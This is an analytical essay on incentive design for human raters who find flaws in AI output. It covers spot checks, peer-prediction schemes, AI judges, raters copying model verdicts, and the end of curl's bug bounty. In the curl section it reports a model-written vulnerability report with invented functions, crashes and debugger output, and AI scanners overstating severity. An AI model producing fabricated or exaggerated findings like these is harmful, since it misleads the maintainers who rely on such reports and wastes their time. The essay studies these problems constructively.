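| 20% | $56 | $250 | 49% |
| 10% | $28 | $500 | 27% |
| 5% | $14 | $1,000 | 14% |
| 1% | $3 | $5,000 | 3% |

In each row, the careful rater loses an average of $150 per batch and the skimmer $400, so the incentive to be careful is always $250. When the payer checks less often, the payer spends less and the rater bears more risk. If the reviewer catches only 70% of the missed flaws, every penalty has to rise by 43% to keep the incentive the same.

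The penalties in the lower rows are impractical. Few people would risk $1,000 on a batch that takes ten hours, and a payer could seldom collect it from someone who stops working. The minimum share of passed answers that a payer must recheck therefore depends on the largest penalty it can impose. If that penalty is $100, the payer must recheck half of them. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the payer can identify every missed one without searching.

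### A second rater, or the same rater twice

Having a second rater check the whole batch costs another $300. If the second rater is as careful as the first and works independently, they will find on average 2.1 of the 3 flaws the first rater missed, at about $143 per flaw found.

When two raters check the same batch, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws it contains. If each rater finds seven and five of these are the same, the estimate is 7 × 7 ÷ 5, or about ten. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, marking one catch and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. The method assumes that the raters' findings are statistically independent. If both raters skim the batch and find only the same two obvious flaws, the estimate is two, and the payer would conclude that nothing was missed.

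A cheaper idea is to show raters some items twice and see whether they give the same answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* recommends this for comparison tasks, where raters who differ in taste should still agree with themselves. If an annotator attends to a share η of the items and guesses on the rest, the chance that two labels for the same item agree is

½ + η × (1 − δ) ÷ 2

where δ allows for people who change their minds despite paying attention. With δ at 2%, an annotator who attends to everything agrees with themselves 99% of the time. One who attends to 80% of the items does so 89% of the time, and one who always guesses 50%. In the researchers' calculations, this beat even an ideal expert check over a wide range of sample sizes, with the biggest advantage where preferences were nearly even. They did not try it on working raters.

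The method relies on careless answers being random, but a careless rater looking for flaws mostly reports nothing, which is very consistent. In the running example, if catches are independent across repeats, the careful rater would give the same verdict on 95.8% of repeated answers and the skimmer on 96.8%, so the payer would end up rewarding the skimmer. A rater who always prefers the longer of two answers, or who remembers their earlier choices, would also look perfectly consistent.

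### An AI as judge of reports

An AI judge can read every report for very little money, and it works best when it only has to compare a report with a known flaw. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model decided whether findings about software matched evidence of known security holes. It agreed with two doctoral students in security in 48 of 50 cases and wrongly rejected genuine matches in the other two. The researchers also checked every finding it had accepted and found only one mistake.

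It is harder to decide whether a reported error is real. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) compared the judgments of a panel of three AI judges with the author's labels on translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The panel identified two-thirds of the major errors, and two-thirds of what it called major errors were major. It classed many minor errors as acceptable variation, but it never labelled a major error as valid or a valid translation as a major error.

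Judges seem worse at rating severity than at judging correctness, which matters for any bonus that rises with severity. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a judge of programming contest solutions agreed strongly with an expert about whether a solution was correct, but they agreed on severity in only three of seven cases, a sample too small to conclude much from. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that an AI's grades on a Polish legal qualification exam differed substantially from those of human examiners.

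A panel of AI judges gives less protection than its size suggests, because the judges tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors by one automatic judge and found that three language models repeated 80, 81 and 81 of them. The judge had made these errors confidently, which probably makes them easier to share, but a majority vote would have corrected hardly any. A payer who uses AI judges therefore needs people to audit them. In *FinReasoning* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors injected into financial reports, experts looked for cases where the judge had failed to penalize a missed error or a false claim. One expert marked 6,345 of 6,840 verdicts as valid.

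### How workers respond to an AI judge

Raters also react to who judges them. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 American volunteers on Prolific to write messages persuading people to donate to a food bank. They randomly told each person that either an AI or a group of people would evaluate the message. They paid some of them for quality, at one cent per point up to a dollar, plus $10 for one of the 20 best messages.

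Volunteers with human evaluators and no performance pay wrote for about 294 seconds. Performance pay added about 42 seconds when people judged the message and about 26 when the AI did. Among paid volunteers, those with an AI evaluator wrote for about 23 seconds less than those with human evaluators, a difference that was only marginally significant. The drop in effort came from volunteers who cared less about food shortages. An AI evaluator cut their writing time by 36 seconds without performance pay and by 40 seconds with it, so the pay didn't offset the drop. Volunteers who cared more wrote for about as long with either kind of evaluator.

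The volunteers rated the AI as less fair, less transparent and, above all, less able to recognise a good message. Those beliefs about its ability accounted for about a quarter of the lost effort. Telling people that the AI used human criteria, such as whether a message was relatable, didn't help, nor did getting good marks from the AI a week later.

Raters have less reason to do good work if they expect the judge to overlook it. But fundraising messages are a matter of taste, and raters may trust an AI more when it only has to determine whether a line of code fails. Many paid raters have no cause to be committed to, so they may be closer to the less committed volunteers. The effect on quality was also much less clear than the effect on time.

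### Who decides, and who can appeal

Someone who gains or loses money from a verdict is a poor choice to give it. Finders would confirm their own finds too readily; McAleese and colleagues' contractors gave their own critiques inflated ratings even without a flaw bonus. A payer has the opposite temptation, because each rejected report saves a bonus. *AVeCQ* (2023), a design for anonymous crowdsourcing, describes how a payer can act on this temptation even when workers vote. If "yes" leads by one vote, a payer who secretly controls two more workers can change the final answer and, under some pay rules, owe less in total. The usual defences are to pay everyone the same, which rules out rewarding finds, or to use only tasks whose right answers are public.

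An adjudicator should earn the same whichever way the decision goes and should not know who filed the report. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) followed a similar rule with its three AI judges, which decided by majority whether a translation contained an error. The judges did not see which model had translated the passage or how risky the translation was according to other measures.

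Raters also need a way to appeal decisions, particularly those made by an AI. The two mistakes in the 50 sampled code findings would each have cost a finder a bonus. Free appeals would encourage raters to contest every decision, so the payer could ask for a deposit and return it if the appeal succeeds. With a $50 bonus and a $10 deposit, an appeal is worthwhile if the rater thinks it has more than a 17% chance of succeeding, ignoring the time it takes. Raters who lose a dispute over a penalty should also be able to appeal, since the instructions may not have required them to report the flaw they supposedly missed.

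Raters appeal only the mistakes that cost them money, so the adjudicator should also review a random sample of the reports the payer accepted, to catch bonuses paid for false ones. Once settled, these cases can become new gold questions, unless careful people still disagree about them.

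## Paying by comparison with other raters when the true flaws are unknown

Gold questions, planted flaws and spot checks depend on someone knowing or finding out whether an answer has a flaw. Peer prediction instead pays raters by comparing their reports with each other. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the idea in 2005, but their scheme required the payer to know beforehand how raters' reports are correlated, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes. Later schemes require the payer to know much less.

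### Paying for agreement

The simplest version, output agreement, pays two raters whenever they give the same report on the same answer. This can work when there are many possible reports, because raters then rarely match by chance. But a rater looking for flaws can usually report only "flaw" or "no flaw", and most answers are sound, so chance matches are common.

If raters are paid for agreeing with each other, two who always report "no flaw" without doing any work earn more than two careful raters in the running example, where 90% of answers are sound. The idle pair agrees every time. The careful pair agrees on only 95.8% of answers, because they agree on every sound answer but on a flawed one only if both catch the flaw or both miss it.

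Paying raters for agreement gives them little incentive to check answers, even when the other rater is careful. A rater who skims matches a careful partner on 93.8% of answers, and one who checks matches on 95.8%. Checking an answer costs $2.50, so the payer would have to offer more than $125 per agreement for the two extra percentage points to cover it, and would owe that amount on nearly every answer.

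### Subtracting blind agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, repaired this by using the fact that raters review many items. Raters who always give the same report agree just as often on different items as on the same one. Raters who have read the answers agree more often on the same one. The payer can therefore pay for the difference:

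payment = *K* × (agreement on the same answer − agreement on different answers)

To calculate it, the payer checks whether the two raters' reports match on an answer they both reviewed. It then compares the first rater's report on a second answer with the second rater's report on a third. Each "agreement" is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so a match on the shared answer adds *K* and a match across the other two deducts *K*. The payer chooses the answers at random after the raters report, so raters can't tell which ones will be used for the deduction.

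Two raters who always report "no flaw" match both times, so they each earn 1 − 1 = 0. The table gives the average payments for other ways of working, assuming each answer has a 10% chance of containing a flaw.

| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same answer | Agreement on different answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report "no flaw" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flag 7% of answers at random | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0 |
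| Both skim | 96.8% | 96.1% | 0.7 points |
| One checks, one skims | 93.8% | 91.3% | 2.5 points |
| Both check | 95.8% | 87.0% | 8.8 points |

If the other rater checks, checking instead of skimming raises the difference by 6.3 points, which is worth $2.50 once *K* reaches about $40. Each careful rater then earns about $353 for the batch, almost the same as under the $50 flaw bonus, even though nobody has confirmed any flaws. But the payer needs two raters, so pays that sum twice.

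The payments are also erratic. With *K* at $40, on average, 12 or 13 answers in the batch would earn the rater $40 each, about four would cost the rater $40 each, and the rest would pay nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) suggests averaging the deduction over all available pairs of answers, which makes pay steadier without changing the average payment.

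Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else works hard and reports honestly, each rater does best to do the same, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays raters more. Doing nothing is also stable, because a rater earns nothing by reading if the other rater never reads. In the example, raters who all check come out 53 cents ahead per answer after the cost of their time, so they have a reason to prefer that outcome, but only if they trust each other to read.

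The scheme also sets a reporting threshold, which is easy to overlook. Let *q* be the probability that the other rater flags this particular answer. If the other rater flags 7% of answers overall, changing a report from "no flaw" to "flaw" changes the average payment by

2 × *K* × (*q* − 7%)

With a careful partner who never makes false reports, *q* is 70% of the probability that the answer has a flaw. The rater should therefore report any flaw that is more than 10% likely, whereas an ordinary accuracy bonus sets the threshold at 50%. But if a specialist is certain of an error that only one rater in 20 would notice, reporting it costs the specialist $1.60 on average when *K* is $40. Peer prediction is therefore a poor way to pay for rare expertise, because it rewards raters for flaws that others are likely to find.

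### More than two possible reports

A payer may want raters to distinguish minor flaws from serious ones. When one rater reports a minor flaw, the other is more likely than usual to report a flaw of either kind, so if the payer rewards only exact matches, the raters can gain by calling every flaw minor.

Shnayder and colleagues deal with this through correlated agreement, which counts two reports as matching if they occur together more often than chance would produce. For reports *i* and *j*, they define

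Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(*i* and *j* on the same answer) − P(*i*) × P(*j*)

The payer treats a pair of reports as a match if its Δ is positive, then applies the same subtraction as before. In the example, two careful raters both report a flaw on 4.9% of answers. If their reports were unrelated, they would both report one on only 0.49%, so Δ is 4.41 percentage points. Δ for a pair of "no flaw" reports is the same, and adding the two gives the 8.8 points in the table.

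A rater who blindly gives the same report every time earns nothing on average. The expected payment is a sum of whole columns (or rows) of Δ, and each of those sums to zero because the probabilities of the possible reports sum to one. Honest raters earn, on average, the sum of all the positive entries of Δ, which is the highest average possible.

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) points out that the payer only needs to know which pairs of reports are positively correlated, not the exact probabilities. A payer who doesn't know this can estimate it from half of the answers and use the estimate to score the other half, so that raters' reports on an answer don't affect the rule for scoring it.

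Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments by students on a large online-course platform to see how often graded reports cause problems. The condition under which exact matching is safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five. Correlated agreement removes the reward for misreporting, but in roughly half of the 104 questions some grades had the same pattern of correlations, so a student would have lost nothing by swapping them. A rater could likewise lose nothing by calling a serious flaw minor, so a payer who wants accurate severity ratings may still need an adjudicator.

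### Asking raters to predict each other

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, each rater gives their own report and predicts how many others will give each possible report. The scheme rewards accurate predictions and reports that turn out to be more common than raters predicted. If raters expect 5% of their colleagues to report a flaw and 20% do, reporting the flaw scores well. This favours honesty because a rater who has seen a flaw tends to expect more people to see it than a rater who hasn't. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits it as the first scheme for a single question that didn't require the payer to know the probabilities beforehand. But the truth serum's guarantee relies on a very large number of raters per question, and 30 careful reviews of one answer would cost $90. A later version works with small groups, but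 Dasgupta and Ghosh note that raters can earn its maximum reward by all giving the same report.

Thinking about other people's answers may help by itself. An experiment published in 2011 compared social and financial incentives for workers analysing content in an online labour market. Workers were more accurate when the researchers asked them to think ahead about their peers' responses and also tied money to this. Results varied considerably with the difficulty of the task. The experiment is encouraging for schemes that pay raters by comparison with each other, but it doesn't establish that workers understood a payment formula and responded to its incentives, because they may simply have thought harder.

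Other evidence is mixed. The peer truth serum pays more for agreement on a rare report. If 7% of reports are "flaw", a match on "flaw" would pay about 13 times as much as a match on "no flaw". *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* found in 2014 crowdsourcing experiments that the scheme corrected shared biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%. In another 2014 experiment, people settled on uninformative reports. Shnayder and colleagues observe that the successful study offered many possible reports, which made it harder for people to coordinate on a useless one. Coordination is easier for raters who choose only between "flaw" and "no flaw".

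### Expert checks instead of peers

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, raise the more basic objection that the proofs above assume a rater either reads an answer or learns nothing about it. In practice, raters can see at a glance an answer's length or how neatly it is laid out, and can coordinate their ratings on that.

Suppose two raters both flag the seven longest answers in every 100. Their reports always match on the same answer and match 87% of the time on different answers. The difference is 13 points, compared with 8.8 for the pair who check the answers. With *K* at $40, each rater earns $5.21 per answer for almost no work. If they both flagged the longer half of the answers, each would earn about $20 per answer.

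Gao and colleagues prove that a payment scheme with neither known answers nor prior knowledge of the correlations can't rule out raters preferring an easy cue, such as length, to careful judgement. A rule that uses only the raters' reports can't distinguish reports about flaws from reports about length. If the cue has the same statistical pattern as careful judgement, it earns raters the same money for less effort, so they would all prefer it.

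In their alternative, an expert re-reads a random share of the answers, and the rater's pay for those depends on agreement with the expert. The rater gets a flat sum for all other answers. Pay therefore no longer depends on what the other raters do.

Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, using peer prediction instead of flat pay for the answers the expert doesn't check means more expert checks are needed. This holds for every scheme of this type they knew of. Suppose the payer applies the same formula to the expert's reports with *K* at $400, and the expert is as good as a careful rater. With flat pay for the rest, reading the answers becomes worthwhile for a rater once the expert re-reads about 10% of them. If peer prediction with *K* at $40 covers the rest, and all the other raters flag the longest answers, a rater won't start reading until the expert re-reads about 20%.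 The expert checks then have to make up for both the effort of reading and the money the rater loses by no longer matching the other raters.

Among defenders of paying by comparison, Dasgupta and Ghosh had already argued that random checks and known answers waste a great deal of effort at the scale needed to create the right incentives. They also showed that even a tiny chance of a trusted rater on each task makes honest effort essentially the only stable outcome of their scheme, though their model assumes raters have no low-effort cue to share. Shnayder and colleagues accept that coordinating on another cue may pay better than honesty, and regard this as a limitation of the usual model.

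Gao and colleagues also assume that rewards cost the payer nothing, which suits students who work for grades. Raters want money, and rare checks need large rewards, which create risks for careful raters. Even so, Gao and colleagues' argument seems stronger for flaw-finding, because peer prediction needs a second review of every answer. In the example, that second review costs about $350 per batch, while having an expert re-read ten answers at five times the normal cost adds $150. Peer prediction makes more sense when the payer wants two reviews anyway, or when the judgement is a matter of taste that no expert can settle.

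### Raters who consult the same model

If raters all ask the same language model, as some crowd workers already do, their reports will agree without any of them having read anything. This is easier for strangers working from home than agreeing among themselves to flag the longest answers.

Suppose a model flags ten answers in the batch, five of them flawed and five sound. Two raters who copy it score 18 points, twice as much as a careful pair. Copying pays even if the other rater is careful, because the model is partly right. The copyist still scores 5.6 points, or $2.24 per answer with *K* at $40, compared with 53 cents for a careful rater after the cost of reading. A rater who is alone in following an arbitrary cue, such as length, gets no such advantage.

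Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a correction for raters who copy a model's verdicts. The payer runs a model on the same answers and groups them by its verdict. Within each group, the payer then applies correlated agreement, comparing how often two raters agree on the same answer with how often they agree across different answers. Two raters who copied the model agree equally often in both cases, so their payment cancels to zero. Careful raters still agree more on the same answer, because they know things about it that can't be learned from the model's verdict.

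The next table applies this to the example, assuming that the payer's copy of the model gives exactly the same verdicts as the raters'.

| What both raters do | Ordinary score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Check every answer themselves | 8.8 points | 7.1 points |
| Copy the model | 18.0 points | 0 |
| Accept the model's flags and check the other answers | 21.3 points | 4.6 points |

Without the correction, raters earn the most by accepting the model's flags unread. With it, checking those ten flags adds 2.5 points. The correction slightly weakens the incentive to check the batch as a whole, so *K* would have to rise from $40 to about $50.

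Copied reports may not match exactly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider two assumptions. The stronger one is that once the payer knows its own model's verdict, a rater's copy reveals almost nothing more about the truth or about other raters' copies. This protects the payer against raters who read an answer and then mix their own judgement with the model's. The weaker one is that, after the correction, two careful people's reports are more closely related than two copied reports, or than a careful report and a copied one. This is enough to protect the payer against raters who read some answers and guess or copy the rest.

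The researchers tested both assumptions on two kinds of human labels. Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and people recruited on Prolific had compared pairs of AI answers to 10,461 questions. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, labelled the same items three times each. The strong assumption failed, because separate answers from one model remained correlated after the correction. The weaker one generally held when the payer used the same model as the copyists. The one exception was GPT-4 on the comparisons, where two copies were still more closely related than two human experts (0.256 against 0.225 on the researchers' measure), so the corrected score would have paid two copyists more than two experts.

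The researchers then replaced some of the labellers with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label nine times out of ten. The table shows how well three scores distinguished the original labellers from the cheaters. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen labeller scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

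| Labels | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Comparison of AI answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The correction made a large difference only on the comparisons, which are the closest of these tasks to rating AI output. Ordinary correlated agreement fell to 0.43 or lower there in the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, so it tended to rank cheaters above honest workers. The corrected score stayed at about 0.77 or higher in nine crowds out of ten. Labeling half of the items with its own model was usually enough for the payer to do better than ordinary correlated agreement. If the payer doesn't know which model raters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each likely model and keeping the lowest.

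The experiment tested detection, but nobody's pay depended on the score, so it can't show whether paying by the score would lead raters to read more carefully or to look for a model the payer hadn't thought of. The models are also old. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people, whatever human raters still agree on after the correction may be their shared mistakes, which the payer would then reward.

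Zhang and colleagues set aside raters who read an answer and then combine their own judgement with the model's, because they considered this too complicated to be common among cheaters. But a payer who gives raters an AI critic to help find flaws is asking them to do this, and in that case the correction needs the assumption that failed.

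## Invented, padded and machine-written flaw reports

Raters can earn their pay without doing the work by copying a model's verdicts, inventing flaws, reporting one flaw as three, or keeping quiet about a flaw the payer would rather not hear about. Each of these is profitable only under certain payment rules, so the payer can often remove the gain by changing the rules, without working out which raters are honest.

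### Rules that make cheating profitable

| What the rater does | When it pays | What removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a flaw | Every report earns a bonus, or the judge accepts anything plausible | A bonus only for flaws that someone else can reproduce, and a cost for false reports |
| Splits one flaw into several | Each report earns its own bonus | One bonus for all reports that a single fix resolves |
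| Exaggerates a flaw's severity | The bonus rises with severity and the rater helps to set it | An adjudicator who applies written criteria without seeing the rater's suggestion |
| Hides a flaw to please whoever pays | The people who want a clean verdict choose and pay the rater | Random assignment, a fixed fee from a third party and re-checks |
| Gets the locations of planted flaws from the person who planted them | Planted flaws earn a bonus and the planter knows who will review them | Random assignment after planting, from a large pool of raters |
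| Submits a model's text as their own | A model finds flaws for almost nothing and each one earns a bonus | A bonus only for flaws that the payer's own model missed |

If a program fails to check its input and three functions crash as a result, a rater who files three reports at $50 each earns $150 for reporting one mistake. Paying once per fix prevents this but gives the rater no reason to list the other two functions. A small extra payment for each additional function would help.

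Exaggeration can be just as profitable. Under the earlier example's bonuses of $150 for a dangerous flaw and $25 for an ordinary bug, a rater can earn an extra $125 by reporting an ordinary bug as dangerous.

Collusion is hard to spot from results alone. If a payer offers $25 for each of 20 planted flaws, a rater who knows where they are earns $500 without reading anything, while a careful rater who catches 70% of them earns $350 on average. A perfect score would look suspicious, since the careful rater would get one only about once in 1,250 batches, but a cheat can report just 15 flaws and pass for a good rater. If several people plant the flaws, the payer can at least check whether a rater does unusually well on one planter's items.

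### How often people lie when nobody can check

In *Honesty in an Online Labor Market* (2011), Siddharth Suri, Daniel Goldstein and Winter Mason asked 175 Mechanical Turk workers to roll a die and report the result, and paid them 25 cents plus 25 cents per point. Honest reports would average 3.5. The workers' reports averaged 3.91, about what you would expect if one worker in six always claimed a six and the rest told the truth. When workers had to report 30 rolls each, the average was only 3.57.

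Someone who rolls a die in private can report one six without raising suspicion, but 30 sixes in 30 rolls would be implausible. A payer should therefore be wary of paying for a single claim that nobody can check, such as whether the rater ran the code. With a long series of reports, the payer can compare the rater's pattern with other raters' work.

A later experiment on the same platform found more dishonesty. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* (2021), a substantial majority of workers shirked and lied when they reported how many heads they had flipped. Asking workers to swear to tell the truth cut the share who told big lies by about 27%, but it didn't reduce shirking. A pledge costs almost nothing and might discourage some invented flaws, but it probably won't get a skimming rater to read more carefully.

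### Who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years.

They made four changes:

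- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common fund.
- They sent independent staff to repeat a random share of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

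The experiment shows that the package as a whole produced these results, but not how much each part contributed, because the same plants got every part. Random assignment and the fixed fee removed the reward for pleasing the plant, but they gave auditors no reason to measure carefully, so the re-checks may have been essential. The accuracy pay began only in the second year, but comparing the two years can't isolate its effect, because by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the re-checks were real.

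A company that reviews AI answers for a developer is in a similar position if the developer can hire a different reviewer after an unwelcome report. Copying only the cheapest of the four changes might not be enough.

### Machine-written work on crowd platforms

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a text-summarising task. For the most recent measurement, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted to using a model.

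On the basic version of the survey, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk were flagged. About 41% of those on Mechanical Turk also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Mechanical Turk has since closed, which makes the Prolific figure more relevant today, but that 8% was only four people. The survey also asked people for their opinions, and specialists who write critiques may behave differently.

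The flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, against six for the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A payer who looks only for suspiciously quick work would miss them. 67% of them correctly answered a multiple-choice question that tested whether they had understood the survey, compared with 91% of the others. Current models answer that question easily, so these participants probably used a model for the writing and clicked through the rest. Simple gold questions may still catch people like this for a while.

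Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, but at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Everyone was paid $1.25 whatever they wrote, so the block made one shortcut harder without giving participants any reason to do the work. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people not to use AI and flagged none of them. Adding this request costs nothing, but the difference from the other group, where they flagged four people, could easily be chance.

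A payer can also remove the gain from copying a model's critiques by running the model first and paying only for flaws it missed. In the example batch, a model flagged ten answers, five of them flawed. At $50 per confirmed flaw, a rater who submits its critiques earns $250 for a few minutes' work, while a careful rater earns $350 for ten hours. Excluding the flaws the model found leaves the copier with nothing, and five flaws remain in the other 90 answers. Checking those answers rather than skimming them costs the rater an extra $225 of time and finds 2.5 more flaws, so the bonus has to rise to $90 per flaw. A rater with a better model could still collect the bonus, but the payer would be paying for flaws it didn't already know about.

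### The end of the curl bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its developers began paying for reports of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in April 2019, through a platform called HackerOne. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026.

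Checking flaw reports had become a heavy burden for the curl project. By September 2025, it had received almost 600, of which only a small fraction were valid, and three or four more arrived each week. The first assessment of each report took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the team's seven members, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

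Some reports were entirely invented. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a set of slides, Stenberg debunks one written by a model. It attributed the flaw to a function that didn't exist, described a crash that hadn't happened and included made-up debugger output. Other reporters exaggerated. In an extract from his announcement that LWN published, Stenberg complains that people twisted whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and argued for it at great length.

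In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 16 January. Some described genuine bugs, but none described a vulnerability, so all seven counted as false reports under the bounty's rules.

After ending the bounty, the project moved from HackerOne to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne in March without rewards. The invented reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that about 15% to 16% of reports proved to be vulnerabilities, a return to the 2024 level.

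Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools for the change, rather than the end of the bounty. He told Elektroniktidningen, in *New problem*, that countless other projects had seen the same change, including many that don't use HackerOne. Ending the payments may still have discouraged some people who were only after the money, but we can't tell from curl's experience how many, because the tools improved at about the same time.

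The number of reports kept growing without payment. The project was receiving more than one report a day by May, twice the rate of 2025, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), and about ten a day during one stretch in October. People evidently have other reasons to report flaws, such as public credit or interest in what their tools can do.

### Real finds and exaggerated ones

AI-assisted reporters have found many real flaws. Even before the bounty closed, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to Swedish press coverage quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. By mid-November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In October it brought a release forward to fix 22 of them, including its first high-severity vulnerability since 2023 (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). Later that month, Stenberg wrote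 in *ignore the slop* (2026) that every report from the last few months had involved AI to some extent.

The remaining weakness is judging what matters. In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single message. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
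| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, so calling the batch 89% false would be misleading. The maintainers had also recently tightened their criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. A human engineer's week of work on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, had a similar outcome. It produced 22 issues, one of which the project was treating as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 12 June.

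curl paid nothing for either set of reports, so money can't be the only reason for overstated severity. Stenberg observes that human reporters also struggle to tell a bug from a vulnerability. Yet their errors mostly go one way. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he describes it as almost unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem. A bonus that rises with severity would strengthen a habit that reporters already have.

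### The cost of a free report

As with a flaw bonus, a report is worth submitting whenever the expected reward exceeds the cost of writing it, since the payer bears the cost of checking. If *B* is the reward for an accepted report, *a* the chance of acceptance and *w* the cost of writing, the condition is

*a* × *B* > *w*

If an accepted report earns $500, a person who spends two hours writing one, at $50 an hour, needs at least a 20% chance of acceptance to break even. If a model writes the report for ten cents, a chance of one in 5,000 is enough. The effort of writing used to filter out weak reports for free, and models have largely removed that filter.

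The programme's average cost for each real flaw is

*B* + *h* ÷ *a*

where *h* is the cost of checking one report. With three hours of checking, also at $50 an hour, that is $150.

| Share of reports accepted | Cost per real flaw with a $500 reward | Cost per real flaw with no reward |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| 5% | $3,500 | $3,000 |
| 1% | $15,500 | $15,000 |

At a 1% acceptance rate, a reporter who submits 100 machine-written reports makes $490 on average and costs the programme $15,500. Ending the reward removes the reporter's profit, but if the reports keep coming, the programme saves only $500 per flaw and still has to pay for checking. The curl project now has roughly this problem. It accepts a good share of reports but receives far too many. People who run the same tools also find the same flaws, so the maintainers have to read duplicates.

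A payer can reduce *h* by requiring a test that triggers the flaw. Such a test would have immediately exposed the invented crash in Stenberg's slides. He says that AI-assisted reports now often include good tests, so the requirement would add little work for honest reporters. Someone must still judge whether a real crash matters, and curl's maintainers now spend much of their time doing that.

### Deposits, reputations and caps

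A deposit works like the penalty for false reports described earlier. If reporters lose a deposit *D* whenever the programme rejects a report, submitting pays only if

*a* × *B* > *w* + (1 − *a*) × *D*

Suppose a real flaw is worth $2,000 to the programme. After paying the $500 reward, the programme gains $1,500 from each real flaw, so spending $150 to check a report is worthwhile only if the report has more than a 10% chance of being right. A deposit of about $56 discourages reports with a lower chance than that.

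The programme must decide which rejections cost the reporter money. If Anthropic had submitted its 45 reports under these terms and lost the deposit on everything except the five vulnerabilities, it would have earned $2,500 and lost $2,240, a net gain of $260. Under that rule, reporters would stop sending real bugs that they weren't sure counted as vulnerabilities. If Anthropic had lost the deposit only on the four reports that found no bug, its net gain would have been $2,276.

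Deposits also deter people who can't spare $56, however good their evidence. And they give the payer another reason to reject good reports, unless lost deposits go to a third party.

A platform can use reputation instead of a cash deposit, letting people with a record of confirmed flaws submit freely and limiting everyone else. People with a good record have something to lose, because the record takes time to earn and a few invented flaws can destroy it. But the limits also apply to newcomers, some of whom will have found serious flaws. Threats work badly on people with nothing to lose. The curl project had warned that it would ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wasted its time, but the bad reports continued, perhaps because a banned reporter can open another account.

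A submission cap limits how much checking any one person can demand. It also encourages reporters to choose their stronger reports, since a weak one uses up a place. In October, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed changes to the code) at a time, whether or not they use AI, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October. The same limit on flaw reports would have held back most of the scanner's 45, including some of the five real vulnerabilities. An exception for severe flaws would solve that but give every reporter a reason to call a flaw severe.

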